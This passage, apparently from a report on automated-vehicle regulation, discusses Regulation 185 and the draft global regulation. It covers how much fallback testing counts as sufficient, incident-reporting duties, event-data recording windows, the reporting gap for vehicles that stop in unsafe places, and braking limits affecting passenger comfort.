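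How much testing is enough remains a matter of judgement. In April, the European Commission proposed guidance on the meaning of "sufficient" tests of the fallback response. According to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs, "sufficient" refers to the scope of the tests, and the manufacturer is encouraged to justify which scenarios it uses and how many. The proposal dropped earlier references to numbers of users and to statistical methods for choosing a sample size.

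This flexibility exists because a shuttle on one fixed route needs fewer test scenarios than a car that drives across a continent. But without a statistical benchmark, a manufacturer could present ten successful stops as ample evidence, although so few runs prove very little. An assessor can still ask what failure rate the tests rule out, and a good safety case would already include that figure.

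A British paper from September identifies requirements in Regulation 185 that have no specific assessment provision, and assessment provisions that correspond to no requirement. Japan raised a related problem in October. When driving software uses a single AI model from perception to decision, it is harder to reproduce a failure or find its cause. A manufacturer may then be able to show that the car slowed in a test, but not that it slowed because it had detected the sensor fault.

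The guidance that would settle some of these questions is not final. The latest version dates from 13 November, and the UN forum may adopt it in March 2027 (GlobalAutoRegs, *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation*, 2026). The guidance is meant to explain the rules without adding obligations.

### Reports from vehicles on the road

Faults not anticipated in testing may first appear in daily service. According to Consumer Reports, the draft global regulation would require manufacturers to notify authorities promptly of critical occurrences, submit short-term reports on significant and critical events, and report periodically on wider trends.

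Some reports can reveal a problem before it causes a crash. Proposed guidance lists loss of redundancy, reduced computing capability and hardware failures that compromise the system's ability to drive as reportable problems (GlobalAutoRegs). Another proposal includes communication problems, such as an interrupted connection to remote staff (GlobalAutoRegs). A car that lost its backup sensor but drove safely to a repair shop could therefore appear in the records.

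Vehicles must also store data for later investigation. The June amendment requires images from seven seconds before a recorded event to seven seconds after it. A car at 90 km/h travels 175 m in seven seconds, so the images would cover the whole approach to an obstacle reported 150 m ahead. They would miss the start of a fault that took eight seconds to detect, as in the simulated platoon. They might also miss the danger after a stop. Braking from 90 km/h at 4 m/s² takes just over six seconds, so if the recorded event is the start of braking, the images end less than a second after the car stops.

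### Stops in unsafe places

One reporting category covers vehicles that fail to reach a mitigated risk condition when they need to. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, SAE pointed out in April 2026 that the regulation did not require a report in this category if the vehicle reached its final state in an unsafe place or came into conflict with other traffic on the way.

SAE cited the regulation's limits as a reason to revise the guidance to match it, and did not ask for wider reporting. GlobalAutoRegs' list of the June amendments to the global regulation contains no change to this item, so the vote appears to have left the gap in place.

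In July, the working group changed the guidance instead. It removed the wording about the chosen stopping place and added an example of a reportable failure, in which the vehicle does not reach a safe state in the way the manufacturer's safety case describes (GlobalAutoRegs). The group postponed a decision on cases where the stopping place may have contributed to a later collision with the stationary vehicle. The table applies the revised guidance to some typical events.

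| Event | Report required? |
|---|---|
| The car needs to stop but never reaches a final state | Yes, under this item |
| The safety case promises a stop on the shoulder, but the car stops in its lane without attempting to reach it | Yes, by the new example |
| The car stops in its lane as the safety case describes, and other drivers swerve around it | Not under this item |
| Another vehicle hits the stopped car | Yes, as a collision |

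The third case could still be reportable under a different item, as a failure to meet the driving requirements. But if the duty is to aim for a safe place, as SAE reads it (GlobalAutoRegs), a car that tries and fails to reach the shoulder has arguably complied, even if it stops somewhere dangerous.

Sound arguments support the narrower rule. Without a definition of an unsafe place, one manufacturer might report every stop in a lane and another none, and regulators could not compare their reports. Guidance also cannot create a duty that is not in the regulation. Collisions are already reportable as critical occurrences, according to another working paper on GlobalAutoRegs. Finally, the best stopping place available to a car with failed sensors may look unsafe to anyone who does not know about the failure.

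The argument for wider reporting is that a problem can be serious before it causes a collision. During the San Francisco power cut, stopped robotaxis delayed an ambulance and fire crews without hitting anything. If a fleet repeatedly stopped in fast lanes and other drivers always managed to avoid the cars, a record limited to collisions would show nothing until a driver hit one.

Consumer Reports wants crash and incident reports to state whether the vehicle left its operational domain, had a relevant failure, asked a person to take over, began a minimal risk manoeuvre or used remote help. It also asks for the distance driven. The counts are hard to interpret without it, since ten dangerous stops in 100,000 miles are a far worse record than ten in 10 million.

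Regulators could avoid having to define "unsafe" by collecting facts about every stop in a traffic lane, such as its position and duration. Waymo's count of long stops during the power cut shows that an operator can produce such figures. California DMV's *AVIM 2026-001 Reporting Requirements* (2026) already requires quarterly reports on immobilised Level 4 and 5 vehicles. For privately owned cars, manufacturers must count the cases but need not give the time or place.

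California DMV's *Dynamic Driving Task Performance Relevant System Failure Reporting Template*, a separate form for system failures, calls for latitude and longitude to four decimal places. The fourth decimal place of latitude corresponds to about 11 m, which is precise enough to identify an intersection but not to distinguish a traffic lane from the shoulder next to it. A report on a stop would therefore also need to name the lane.

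Conflicts on the way to a stop are harder to count, but the European Commission presented relevant data in October. According to GlobalAutoRegs's summary, researchers tested safety indicators on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 and time to collision 0.832 at distinguishing crashes from normal driving, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Those scores are good enough to help find cases to review, but they would be a weak basis for automatic reporting, because normal driving is so common that even a low error rate would produce many false reports.

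UN negotiators will return to the question in the second phase of their work, whose first meeting starts on 7 December 2026. Britain has asked what manufacturers should report after a controlled stop. Canada proposes replacing "end states" in the rules with "possible vehicle resting positions" and requiring the system to select a condition as well as try to reach it (GlobalAutoRegs). If manufacturers had to record that selection, an investigator could see whether the system had evaluated a safer place and ruled it out, or had never evaluated one.

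### Evidence about comfort

The published summaries of Regulation 185, the global regulation and their guidance mention no requirement for evidence about passenger comfort. NHTSA's list of possible chapters for its new guidance includes accessible design and crashworthiness but not comfort. The nearest thing to a comfort requirement is a limit on braking. According to GlobalAutoRegs, an amendment from May put a deceleration of 4 m/s² in an annex table that also refers to fallback. Regulation 157 uses the same figure for a controlled stop.

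Such a limit would make a stop less unpleasant for people wearing seat belts, but the balance experiment suggests that it would not prevent standing passengers from falling. On a bus, which Regulation 185 also covers, braking that throws people to the floor is a safety risk, so the manufacturer should address it in the safety case even if nobody asks about comfort. How smoothly a private car brakes after a false alarm is largely left to the manufacturer.
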